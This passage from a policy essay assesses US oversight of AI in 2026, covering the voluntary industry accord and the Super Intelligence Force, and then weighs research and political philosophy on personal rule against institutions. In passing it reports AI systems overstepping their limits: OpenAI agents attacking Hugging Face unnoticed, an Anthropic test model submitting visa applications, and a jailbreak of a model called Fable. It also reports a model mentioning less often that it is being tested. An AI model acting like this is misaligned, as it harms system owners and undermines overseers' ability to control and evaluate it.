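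The companies agreed to put "robust internal controls" on their AI, to have an independent outside auditor assess whether the controls work, and to set up a board committee at each company to evaluate the auditors' reports. They also said they would try to ensure that their AI does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). The accord has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The text also leaves open the possibility of turning the companies' commitments into binding law later.

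The accord borrows its structure from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires listed companies to have internal controls, an independent auditor and an audit committee of the board. It also created a body to inspect the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord leaves out the penalties, which Congress added because existing audits had failed to catch the frauds. Auditing AI is also harder than auditing accounts, because accountants have had agreed standards for decades, while AI testers still disagree about what their results mean.

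Supporters saw the accord as a reasonable compromise. House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of principles that would provide oversight and transparency. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said it was an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including innovation that makes models safer. The day before, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which shows that companies sometimes restrain themselves.

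Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Even Amodei, who had just signed, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they agreed to.

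Trump expected enforcement to come from the companies "policing each other", since their businesses were at stake, as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. If Amazon did report the Fable jailbreak, companies can police each other in this way, and a rival's engineers may well spot a flaw before any official does. But a rival gains from exaggerating the flaw, so someone neutral would have to check its complaint, and it has no reason to report a bad practice that it shares.

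The president is not an obvious choice for that neutral role. Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. This doesn't show that the couple got anything in return, but a regulator who accepted a gift from a company they oversee would be in serious trouble.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force. Creating the force already departed from a literal reading of Trump's September post.

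Clayton is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, during Trump's first term and later served as the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He therefore knows a great deal about disclosure, audits and enforcement, which would help make the accord effective. He is not a specialist in machine learning, and he already has a demanding job coordinating the US intelligence agencies.

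The other leaders also have full-time jobs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC, Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor runs the federal government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks as members. The Force therefore has excellent access to the president but very little independence from him. Trump did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out the next day.

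The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. This started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, which ends on 12 February 2027, counting from the meeting. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that members agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". Members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

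The most useful part of the plan is a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, shows why officials might want one. The Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they stated no penalty, so compliance depends on how seriously companies take them.

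Michael, who is in charge of building the system, is a senior Pentagon official. Anthropic would therefore be reporting its worst mistakes to a department it went to court against over the supply-chain label. That is awkward, because people report mistakes more readily to an office that isn't looking for evidence against them.

### Which tasks the government performs

The table sets the federal measures against the seven tasks of oversight.

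| Task | Federal measures so far | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Getting information from developers | Voluntary review, planned incident reporting, FTC subpoenas | Companies' consent, except for the subpoenas |
| Testing models | CAISI assesses frontier models | Companies' consent for access before release |
| Setting a standard | Internal controls promised in the accord | The companies themselves |
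| Deciding on release | Export-control letters and informal requests | The president's interest and a doubtful reading of the law |
| Enforcing the decision | The threat of another letter, consumer protection cases | The president's interest, and proof of unfairness or deception for the FTC |
| Investigating incidents | The FTC's inquiry | A link to consumer protection |
| Keeping a record for successors | No public record of how officials judge models | Whatever officials decide to keep |

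Testing is the best covered of the seven. CAISI has technical staff, and Anthropic has promised to let federal authorities test its new models. Voluntary cooperation may also be enough for some related work. In July the administration set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share the software flaws they find, as Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports. Hospitals and banks want those flaws fixed, and AI companies gain little by hiding them, so nobody has to force any of these organizations to take part.

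Decisions about releasing models depend most on the president. In June the government stopped one model and delayed another within two weeks, but by late September Trump was promising not to limit development at all, though the relevant law hadn't changed. He might change course again if a serious incident frightened him, and he could then act quickly through an export-control letter. But neither the companies nor the people the oversight is supposed to protect can plan around his mood.

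No federal body sets a binding standard for how dangerous a model may be, and none is permanently responsible for investigating AI incidents the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. The Force could recommend both a standard and an investigator in February, and the accord's sentence about codification gives it an opportunity to do so. Congress would have to grant most of the necessary powers, and members have introduced bills that would grant them.

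Trump's modest claim therefore holds for stopping a model that officials already suspect, unless the company challenges the order in court and wins. It fails for finding out which models to suspect, since the government learned of the Fable jailbreak from a company, and even OpenAI didn't notice its own agents attacking Hugging Face. The claim is also weak when applied to what the next president will inherit. Anthropic's promises depend on a letter that Commerce can revise, the framework for reviewing models is unpublished, and a new president could dissolve the Force on their first day, just as Trump revoked Biden's order on his.

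## Does high intelligence make a leader a good judge of technical risk?

Taken literally, Trump's September post makes the safety of AI depend on the president's IQ. Intelligence tests consist of short problems with one correct answer each, such as continuing a series of numbers, completing a pattern of shapes or working out what follows from a few statements. Psychologists scale the results so that the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. People who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on the others, and psychologists use the term "general intelligence" for whatever these abilities share.

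High intelligence helps. Simonton (2006), in *Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership*, calls cognitive capacity the best single predictor of job performance in a wide range of occupations, and a president with a high IQ would probably follow a briefing on jailbreaks faster than one with a lower IQ. But the decision that follows the briefing has no known correct answer. Stanovich, in *What intelligence tests miss*, argues that the tests leave out judgement and decision making, which most people would count as part of good thinking. Someone can solve every problem on an intelligence test and still pay attention only to the evidence that suits them.

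### Do clever people lead better?

More intelligent leaders tend to be slightly better leaders. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, pooled 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If both traits follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen leaders would be the better one about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Judge and colleagues concluded that the relationship was considerably weaker than researchers had thought.

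Even the 0.27 figure includes an upward correction, because leaders vary less in intelligence than the general public. When leaders took an intelligence test and other people rated their effectiveness, the figure was 0.17, or about 55 percent in the same comparison. Intelligence also mattered less when leaders were under stress, so it may help a president least in an emergency.

Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, found that managers' ratings for good leadership rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. They studied 379 mid-level managers, most of them in Europe, and collected anonymous ratings from 2,905 of the managers' subordinates, colleagues and superiors. They had intelligence scores, from a 12-minute test, for only 171 of the managers.

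The study tested a theory Simonton published in 1985. Under this theory, a leader needs to be cleverer than most of the group, or rivals will criticise them successfully, but a leader who is far cleverer becomes hard to understand. The best IQ for a leader is therefore about 18 points above the group's average. For the office staff these managers led, that meant a peak near 124, and the observed peak of 120 was close enough to be consistent.

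The ratings measured how managers came across to the people around them, so they do not show that a president with an IQ of 140 would judge AI worse than one with an IQ of 120. The falling part of the curve also depends on few people. The scores roughly followed a bell curve with an average of 111, so only about ten of the 171 managers can have scored above 130. If the finding is right, elections may not select the cleverest available overseer, because voters may prefer a leader they find easier to follow. Simonton had earlier found that highly intelligent presidents were much less likely to win by a landslide.

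His study of presidents is the closest research to Trump's claim, but it relies on poor data. Few if any presidents have a certified IQ score, and most died before the tests existed. In 1926 the psychologist Catharine Cox estimated the IQs of 301 historical figures from biographies, by comparing the ages at which they reached intellectual milestones with the normal ages for children. Only eight of the 301 were US presidents. Simonton estimated the IQs of the other 34 presidents statistically, using two related measures. The first, "Intellectual Brilliance", came from raters who read anonymous personality descriptions and ticked adjectives such as "curious", "inventive" and "wise". The second, openness to experience, came mostly from questionnaires that biographers filled in.

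Historians' ratings of the presidents correlated between 0.31 and 0.35 with the estimated IQs, and more strongly, at 0.56, with Intellectual Brilliance. Unlike the managers' ratings, the historians' ratings did not fall at the top of the intelligence range. However, John Quincy Adams has the highest estimated IQ, between 165 and 175, and historians rate him only slightly above average.

The estimates for some presidents are close to guesswork. George W. Bush's estimated IQ ranges from 111 to 139, depending on which version of Cox's figures is used, and all of these numbers derive from a single openness score that its creators called tentative. Biographies also document precocious children from educated families better than those from poor families. And a biographer who knows that a presidency went well may describe the president as wise, which would inflate the correlation even if the raters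 never saw the president's name.

Simonton (2018), in *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance*, reported that estimated IQ was no longer a statistically significant predictor of greatness once he accounted for years in office, years at war, scandals, assassination and whether the president had been a war hero. Intellectual Brilliance still was, but it raised the share of the differences that the model explained only from 77 to 82 percent. He concluded that choosing heads of state by IQ "will not accomplish anything useful". The article openly criticises Trump, but its main figures come from the 2006 study, a decade before he took office. A larger difficulty is that historians were rating whole presidencies, so their ratings also reflect things unrelated to a president's judgement of technical risk, such as being assassinated, which improves the rating.

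### Does intelligence protect against bias?

Someone who oversees AI alone needs to notice their own mistakes. The bias blind spot is people's tendency to think themselves less biased than others. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) described common thinking errors to participants and asked how prone they and other people were to each. Participants with higher self-reported scores on a college admissions test had slightly larger blind spots, though people may misremember or exaggerate their scores.

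Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, gave 1,057 American and Canadian adults a short reasoning test instead. The correlation between ability and the blind spot was 0.20 in both of their experiments, which is small but consistent with the earlier result. The cause is less clear. In the first experiment, higher-scoring participants rated themselves as less biased. In the second, their self-ratings were similar to other participants', but they rated other people as more biased. The questions may also have created part of the effect, because participants first read that people in general show a certain bias, which gave them a good reason to attribute it to the average person but not to themselves.

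The second experiment also measured how biased people were, and intelligence did help with some biases. Higher scorers were less likely to let an irrelevant number influence their estimates, to judge a decision by its outcome, or to accept a bad argument because they agreed with its conclusion. But they were just as prone to the halo effect, in which one attractive quality affects how people judge everything else about a person, and to taking credit for successes while blaming circumstances for failures. A president who decides about AI after talking to charming chief executives is exposed to both of these biases. For five of the six biases tested, people who thought themselves unusually unbiased were no less biased than others.

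A better-known claim is that clever people use their intelligence to defend what they already believe. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues showed about 1,100 Americans a small table of results that was easy to misread. They told some participants that the numbers came from a skin cream trial, and others that the same numbers described crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. More numerate people did better on the skin cream question. On the gun question, their skill helped mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate Democrats and Republicans disagreed the most.

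This finding has not held up well. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), for which the researchers fixed their analysis in advance, did not find that people with more numerical skill reasoned in a more partisan way, so it would be wrong to say that a high IQ makes a leader more stubborn. There is better support for the more cautious claim that intelligence has very little relation to myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it favours one's own side. Stanovich et al. (2013) found this in a review of research on the bias. In one study, people listed more arguments for their own position than against it, and the more intelligent people did so just as much as the rest. A president's IQ would therefore be almost no help in predicting how that president will treat unwelcome evidence about AI.

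### When can a leader trust their gut?

A defender of personal oversight might answer that experience matters more than test scores. Some experts do make very good decisions they can't explain. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders who sensed that a building was about to collapse, while Daniel Kahneman spent decades documenting confident experts who were wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two tried to work out when each of them was right.

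Kahneman and Klein agreed that intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The same signs must reliably precede the same events, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions. Anaesthetists get better feedback than radiologists, because a patient under anaesthetic reacts within minutes, while a radiologist may never learn that they missed a tumour. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts work in environments too irregular for much reliable intuition to develop. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor sign of being right, because people feel it in irregular environments too.

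AI is not a very regular field. New models arrive every few months with different abilities, and OpenAI has had to retire safety tests because its models outgrew them. A sign of danger in one model may mean little in the next. Apollo, for example, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test much less often than a version of its predecessor did.

A president gets even worse feedback. If he allows a risky release and nothing goes wrong, he can't tell whether he judged well or was lucky, and if he blocks a model, he never learns what it would have done.

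By the same test, we should be careful with the intuitions of AI experts. A researcher's feeling that there is a 10 percent chance of human extinction isn't based on practice, because nobody has ever seen it happen. But people who attack a model's safeguards for a living find out within hours whether a jailbreak works, so after hundreds of attempts their hunches about the next one deserve some trust. Presidents also have intuitions worth trusting, mostly about bargaining and other politicians. Kahneman and Klein call such expertise fractionated, meaning that a professional can be skilled at one part of the job and unskilled at another without noticing where the skill ends.

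### Choosing between rival experts

Most leaders would ask experts and find that the experts disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson who can't follow the technical arguments could reasonably choose between two such experts. Trump faced this problem in September 2026, when Amodei asked him to help slow AI down and Huang told him there was too much alarm.

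Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use. The most obvious is the debate between the experts. Even someone who can't check the premises may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. Goldman thought this evidence was useful but unreliable, because quick, fluent answers can come from practice at debating. A clever layperson is also most likely to overrate themselves here, since following an argument feels much like being able to judge it.

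The layperson can also count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman argues that agreement adds evidence only when the experts have reached it at least partly independently. A thousand followers who believe whatever their teacher believes provide no more evidence than the teacher alone. Credentials are a third kind of evidence, and they reflect the judgement of people who could assess the expert's work.

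The fourth is whether either expert has an interest in being believed. This doesn't settle the dispute in Trump's case, because Huang and Amodei both have a commercial stake in the answer.

Goldman thought that the fifth, an expert's track record, might be the best evidence available. A layperson can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but can see whether one happens on the predicted day. Some claims about AI can be checked the same way. Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet came with a deadline, so by September 2027 people will know whether a swarm has done it. If none has, they still won't know whether he was wrong or whether the warning led companies to take precautions. Track records also require someone to write down who predicted what, wait, and score the results.

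### Thabo Mbeki and AIDS

Thabo Mbeki, who became president of South Africa in June 1999, is a good test case because few people doubted his intelligence. He had a master's degree in economics from the University of Sussex and a reputation as an intellectual who read late into the night. By the time he took office, HIV had infected millions of South Africans. In October 1999 he told the upper house of parliament that there were serious concerns about the safety of AZT, a drug used against the virus, and urged its members to read the literature about it on the internet.

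Some of that literature came from a small group of dissidents who denied that HIV causes AIDS or thought the drugs did more harm than the disease. In 2000 Mbeki appointed an advisory panel with roughly equal numbers of dissidents and mainstream scientists. That July, more than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed a declaration that the evidence for HIV as the cause was clear. The panel could not agree, and its report the following year gave separate sets of recommendations. By giving the two sides equal seats, Mbeki lost most of the information he could have got from Goldman's second and third kinds of evidence.

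The delay was clearest with nevirapine, a drug that roughly halved the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby during birth, with one dose for the mother and one for the child. The manufacturer offered it free for five years, and South Africa's medicines regulator registered it for this use in 2001. But the government limited it in public hospitals to two pilot sites in each of the nine provinces, and the Treatment Action Campaign, a patients' group, sued.

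In July 2002 the Constitutional Court ruled that the restriction was unreasonable and violated the constitutional right of access to health care, and ordered the government to lift it without delay. The judges didn't need to be experts on viruses, because they could rely on the regulator's finding that the drug was safe and effective and ask whether the government had a good reason to withhold it. The government approved a national plan for treating adults in November 2003, and large-scale treatment began the next year.

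In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Pride Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) compared the treatment South Africa provided between 2000 and 2005 with what they thought it could have provided, using neighbouring Botswana and Namibia as guides. By 2005, about 23 percent of the people who needed the drugs were receiving them, and the researchers judged that 50 percent had been feasible. They multiplied the shortfall by the benefit of treatment and estimated that more than 330,000 lives were lost. They also estimated that 35,000 babies were born with HIV infections that could have been prevented.

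People who went untreated lost about 2.2 million years of life and the babies lost about 1.6 million, or 3.8 million in total. The babies account for so much of the total because each lost about 46 years, compared with about 7 for each untreated person.

The estimate depends on what was feasible, and critics can reasonably question the comparison with Botswana, which had fewer than two million people, more money per head and generous foreign donors. The drugs were also very expensive until generic manufacturers cut their prices in 2001. But in 2008 the economist Nicoli Nattrass reached a similar figure by comparing South Africa as a whole with one of its provinces, the Western Cape, which had begun treatment earlier. She estimated 343,000 avoidable deaths between 1999 and 2007. Even if the true number were half as high, Mbeki's private reading would have contributed to a disaster.

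South Africa had a competent regulator throughout, but until the court stepped in, it had no way to make the regulator's finding carry weight against the president's opinion. Anyone who thinks experts should advise and leaders should have the final word has to explain what would have happened to those babies without the court.

### Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and interest rates

Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, has long claimed that high interest rates cause inflation. Most economists believe that raising rates lowers inflation, because borrowing becomes more expensive, people and companies spend less, and prices rise more slowly. A minority argue that holding rates low for long enough will eventually bring inflation down, so Erdoğan could have found economists who supported his view. He also appealed to Islamic teaching against usury.

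From 2018, Turkey's President Erdoğan could appoint and dismiss the governor of the central bank by decree. He dismissed one governor in July 2019, another in November 2020 and a third in March 2021, two days after that governor raised the main interest rate to 19 percent. The next governor cut it to 14 percent by the end of 2021 and 8.5 percent by February 2023. Official annual inflation rose from about 20 percent in September 2021 to 36 percent that December, and reached 85.5 percent in October 2022.

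World events can explain only a small part of Turkey's figure. The pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine were raising prices almost everywhere, but inflation in the euro area peaked in the same month at 10.6 percent. In return, Erdoğan got economic growth of about 11 percent in 2021 and won re-election in May 2023. He then appointed orthodox economists, who raised interest rates to 50 percent by March 2024. Inflation peaked again at about 75 percent that May and fell to about 44 percent by December.

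This case is worrying for AI because the feedback was unusually good. The lira fell within hours of some of Erdoğan's decisions, and the statistics office published a new inflation figure every month, yet he kept to his view for almost two years after the interest-rate cuts began. A leader with a mistaken theory about AI would get much weaker feedback.

Economists have studied more systematically whether keeping politicians away from interest rates helps. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation between 1955 and 1988, without visibly slower growth. Adam Posen objected that the laws might not be the cause. A powerful financial sector that opposes inflation could produce both independent central banks and low inflation, in which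 case copying the laws elsewhere would achieve little.

A study of up to 72 countries by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) gives some support to Posen's doubt. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where how often the governor changed was a better predictor of inflation. Turkey fits this pattern well, because its central bank remained legally independent while Erdoğan replaced one governor after another.

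Independent central banks also make mistakes. The US Federal Reserve called inflation "transitory" for much of 2021 and began raising rates only in March 2022, three months before inflation peaked at 9.1 percent. But once its officials recognised the error, they didn't need to persuade a president who had staked his reputation on the earlier view. Independence is easier to justify in central banking than in AI, because parliaments can give a central bank a target, such as 2 percent inflation, and check whether it meets it, while nobody has an equivalent number for AI safety.

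### Bomb programmes under personal rule

Mbeki and Erdoğan overruled experts on subjects that mattered less to them than staying in power. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) found that many rulers treat experts no better when they badly want something only those experts can build. He noticed that states that started nuclear weapons programmes before 1970 generally succeeded within about seven years, while most that started later failed or took much longer, even though the physics had become easier to learn.

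Hymans attributes much of this to management. In a state with professional institutions, scientists can set realistic schedules, report failures and argue with each other. A ruler who governs through personal loyalty tends to demand quick results, set teams against each other and punish bad news. Scientists then stop reporting problems, and the good ones lose interest or leave. Iraq is his main example. Saddam Hussein imprisoned Jafar Dhia Jafar, one of the country's best nuclear physicists, and later put him in charge of the programme. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, after about a decade of expensive work.

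Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) places less weight on meddling by the rulers of Iraq and Libya and more on the weakness of the states they had created, which left them unable to find out what their own scientists were doing. This is closer to the problem of overseeing AI, where developers know far more than the government.

There are serious alternative explanations to Hymans's theory. Export controls, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 all made later programmes harder, whoever was in charge. Stalin's programme also fits the theory poorly. His secret police chief ran it through fear, yet it tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the American one, though with the help of stolen designs. North Korea eventually succeeded too. Building a weapon is also a different task from restraining one, so Hymans's evidence mainly supports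 the narrower point that people who fear a leader give him worse information.

### The successes that nobody counts

Three examples of leaders doing badly prove less than they seem to, because failures are easier to find than successes. Court cases, death estimates and books document the disasters that followed when leaders overruled experts, but usually nobody writes about it when a leader prevents a disaster by overruling them.

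The best-known exception is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Americans learned only decades later that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. Kennedy showed better judgement than his military experts, but the question was mostly about how another political leader would react, which is the kind of question a politician's intuition handles best.

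Evidence from technical cases is mixed. Jimmy Carter's training in nuclear work helped him respond calmly to the accident at Three Mile Island. Trump promoted hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19, which did not work, but he also backed Operation Warp Speed, which helped produce effective vaccines. A fair test would list every occasion on which a leader overruled technical advisers, including those where nothing went wrong, and count how often the leader was right. Nobody seems to have made such a list, and the cases of Mbeki and Erdoğan are not a substitute for one.

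In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident. Such deaths come at more or less random times, and researchers can't select the cases that interest them, which avoids part of the problem. Economic growth changed after these deaths by more than chance would explain, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. The effect appeared mainly in autocracies, with little sign of it in democracies, where other institutions limit what a leader can do. Although the study concerns economic growth rather than AI safety, it suggests that personal control makes outcomes more extreme in both directions. Voters might accept that gamble if they knew a leader was an unusually good judge of AI, but they could not learn this from an IQ score.

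## Why prefer rules and offices to the judgement of the best person?

Suppose voters could recognise someone with unusually good judgement about AI and elected that person president. Anyone who still wanted to bind the president by law would need to explain why, because a rule that stops a wise person from doing the right thing seems to leave everyone worse off.

### Plato's physician

The classic argument for personal rule is in Plato's dialogue *Statesman*, from about 360 BC. Its main speaker, a visitor from Elea, claims that ruling is a science, like medicine. We call someone a physician because they heal people, whether or not they follow a textbook or the patient agrees to the treatment. In the same way, he says, the only true government is one whose rulers know how to govern, whether or not they rule by written law or with their subjects' consent.

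He objects to law because people and situations differ endlessly, so no simple rule can suit them all. He compares law to "an obstinate and ignorant tyrant" who allows no questions, even when something better turns up. If a physician left written instructions before a long journey, came home early, and found that a change in the weather had made a different treatment better, it would be ridiculous for him to obey his own notes.

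This argument applies readily to AI, where a wise overseer who could examine each model would do better than a fixed threshold. President Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That rule would have missed a dangerous model trained with slightly less computing and covered a harmless one trained with slightly more.

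The visitor also imagines a city that runs medicine and navigation entirely by rules. An assembly takes advice from anyone who offers it, then votes on how to treat the sick and steer ships. The city chooses its pilots and physicians by lot, and prosecutes anyone who studies these subjects and reaches conclusions that contradict the rules. The speakers agree that every art would perish, because research would be illegal. Critics of AI regulation often make a similar complaint, which is fair against any rule that nobody can revise.

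But Plato did not conclude that citizens should obey whoever seems cleverest. His speakers agree that a city of a thousand men could not produce even fifty first-rate players of draughts, a board game, let alone fifty men fit to be king. The citizens also could not easily recognise a true king, because a state, unlike a beehive, has no natural head whose superiority everyone can see.

An impostor is also hard to detect. A true statesman sets the law aside because he knows better, and a tyrant acting out of appetite and ignorance claims to do the same. Plato's second-best solution is therefore to let nobody break the laws, which at least contain long experience and some good advice. He thought rigid rules would be bad, but an elected guardian who ignored them out of self-interest would be worse. Among ordinary governments, he ranked rule by one person best when it follows the law and worst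 when it doesn't. Jones and Olken's finding about autocrats who died in office fits this ranking fairly well.

Even a true king would need laws, because he can't sit beside every citizen and tell them what to do. A philosopher with 260 hours a year for AI would also have to write instructions for other people. *Statesman* also praises the skills of judges and orators, which seems odd if only the ruler's wisdom matters. *Above the Law and Out for Justice*, a scholarly chapter on the dialogue, explains this by arguing that the statesman decides when law and consent are good for the city. So Plato's ideal ruler would probably use courts and rules most of the time but keep the right to override them, which is roughly what a thoughtful defender of presidential control wants.

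### Aristotle's reply

Aristotle, Plato's student, answered the argument in the third book of his *Politics*. He accepted that laws are general and can miss particular cases, but he rejected the comparison with medicine. A physician has no reason to treat a patient badly, since he earns his fee by curing the patient. But officials do many things out of spite or to help their friends. A patient who suspected that his enemies had bribed the physician would rather be treated from a textbook.

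On this view, rules are worth having because they protect against bad motives, even if they sometimes produce a worse decision than an honest expert would. This protection matters more when officials have more at stake. After OpenAI's president donated to a committee aligned with Trump, a citizen had some reason to prefer rules to officials' judgement, even if the donation influenced nobody.

Aristotle also noticed that physicians who fall ill call in other physicians, because they don't trust their judgement of their own case. Even skilled people therefore need someone else to check their judgement, and research on the bias blind spot suggests that intelligent people do too.

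Aristotle thought that a group often judges better than one excellent person, just as a feast to which many people bring food is better than a dinner that one person provides. This argument gives only limited support to expert agencies, because a group's members correct each other only if they bring different information and feel free to disagree. Ten testers who read the same company briefing may all make the same mistake.

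Aristotle next argued that one man can't easily supervise many things, so he has to appoint subordinates. He asked what difference it makes whether they were there already or the ruler appointed them because he needed them. For AI it makes some difference, because testers improve with practice. Aristotle also remarked that a monarch shares power with his friends, since other people won't do what the monarch wants. Even a loyal, competent friend may be reluctant to report that the ruler's favourite company has built something dangerous.

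Aristotle's alternative to personal rule was much more flexible than Plato's city of tablets. Officials trained by the law decide what it can't settle, and they can amend it when experience suggests an improvement. He mentions that physicians in Egypt could change a treatment after the fourth day, or earlier at their own risk. Requiring written reasons for overruling AI testers would work similarly.

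Aristotle described law as intellect without desire, but Sadler (2012), in *Aneu Orexeōs Nous*, argues that for Aristotle laws work well only if people of sound understanding write and apply them. Aristotle also conceded that someone whose virtue far exceeded everyone else's should be king for life. But citizens would still have to recognise such a person, which was Plato's difficulty.

### Four premises and how well they hold up

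The modern case for institutions rests on four premises: leaders change, voters can't reliably choose wise ones, power tempts even able people, and some mistakes can't be undone. If these are true, a country should choose a system that works tolerably well under the leaders it is likely to get, even if another would work better under an ideal leader.

James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution, made this argument briefly in *The Federalist 10* (1787): "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm." He was discussing how legislators settle conflicts between groups such as creditors and debtors, so applying the line to a president who oversees technology extends his argument, though in a natural way.

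The philosopher Karl Popper turned the same idea into a general theory of democracy. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) complained that political thinkers since Plato had been asking who should rule. He wanted them to ask how a state can get rid of bad rulers without violence. In his earlier book *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, he asked how to prevent "bad or incompetent rulers" from doing too much damage (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*). Trump's post about a strong and smart president is an answer to who should rule, the question Popper wanted to abandon.

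**Leaders change.** The US Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and the presidency changed hands four times between 2006 and 2026. Institutions change too, since Congress can repeal a law or cut an agency's budget, but they usually change more slowly and keep some staff who remember what happened before.

The sociologist Max Weber explained why succession is especially hard under personal rule. People obey a charismatic leader because they believe that this person has extraordinary qualities, whereas under legal authority they obey whoever holds an office, within the limits the rules set. When a charismatic leader leaves, followers have to find another extraordinary person or turn the leader's authority into an office. A president who is the only guardrail has charismatic authority over AI in this sense. The Super Intelligence Force, which now has a charter,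 might be a first step towards an office if it outlasts Trump.

Weber also warned that permanent officials could use their expertise and secrets to dominate the politicians who were supposed to control them. In 1919 he argued for a directly elected German president, partly as a counterweight to the officials.

**Voters can't reliably choose the wise.** Madison admitted that people with "sinister designs" might win an election and then betray the voters. He argued that a large republic reduces this risk because it has more good candidates for each seat, and because a dishonest candidate finds it harder to fool a large electorate.

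A theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows how much a majority's accuracy depends on the accuracy of each voter. If each of 10,001 voters has a 51 percent chance of choosing the better of two candidates, and decides independently, the majority chooses correctly about 98 percent of the time. If each voter's chance falls to 49 percent, the majority is right only about 2 percent of the time. Real voters watch the same news and influence each other, so their mistakes cancel out much less than they would if everyone decided independently.

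A more basic problem is that a presidential election covers many issues besides AI. Someone may trust one candidate on AI and the other on taxes, immigration and war, but they have only one vote. Even sensible voters could therefore knowingly elect a poor overseer of AI.

**Power tempts even able people.** In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison wrote that a government of angels would need no controls. Since people govern, he argued, a constitution must first give the government enough power to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. He considered elections the main control, but thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". The chief one was to give each branch the means and the motive to resist the others. Teaching American History's annotated edition of *Federalist No. 51* contrasts this with the hope in *The Federalist 10* that elected representatives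 might be unusually public-spirited.

The premise isn't true of every leader. George Washington gave up the presidency after two terms, when no law required him to. But the argument requires only that some able leaders will abuse power and that voters can't tell in advance which ones.

Madison's essays support checks on power better than they support rule by experts. *The Federalist 51* is about rival branches of government, and it warns against creating a power independent of society as a whole, which might side with an unjust majority or act against everyone. An AI agency whose heads nobody could dismiss would be close to such a power. Popper likewise complained that civil servants are difficult, perhaps impossible, to hold accountable. Defenders of presidential control base their democratic objection to expert rule on this problem, and they can also cite Alexander Hamilton's case for a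 single responsible executive in *The Federalist 70*.

However, Madison's rule that nobody may be a judge in their own cause counts against relying on companies to check their own models, or on a president whose popularity depends on an AI boom, instead of on an agency.

**Some mistakes can't be undone.** Popper's remedy for bad governments was to vote them out, which works well if the next government can repair the damage. Turkey raised interest rates again after Erdoğan changed his mind, though savers had already lost a great deal. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, people who have downloaded them can keep their copies even if voters replace the government.

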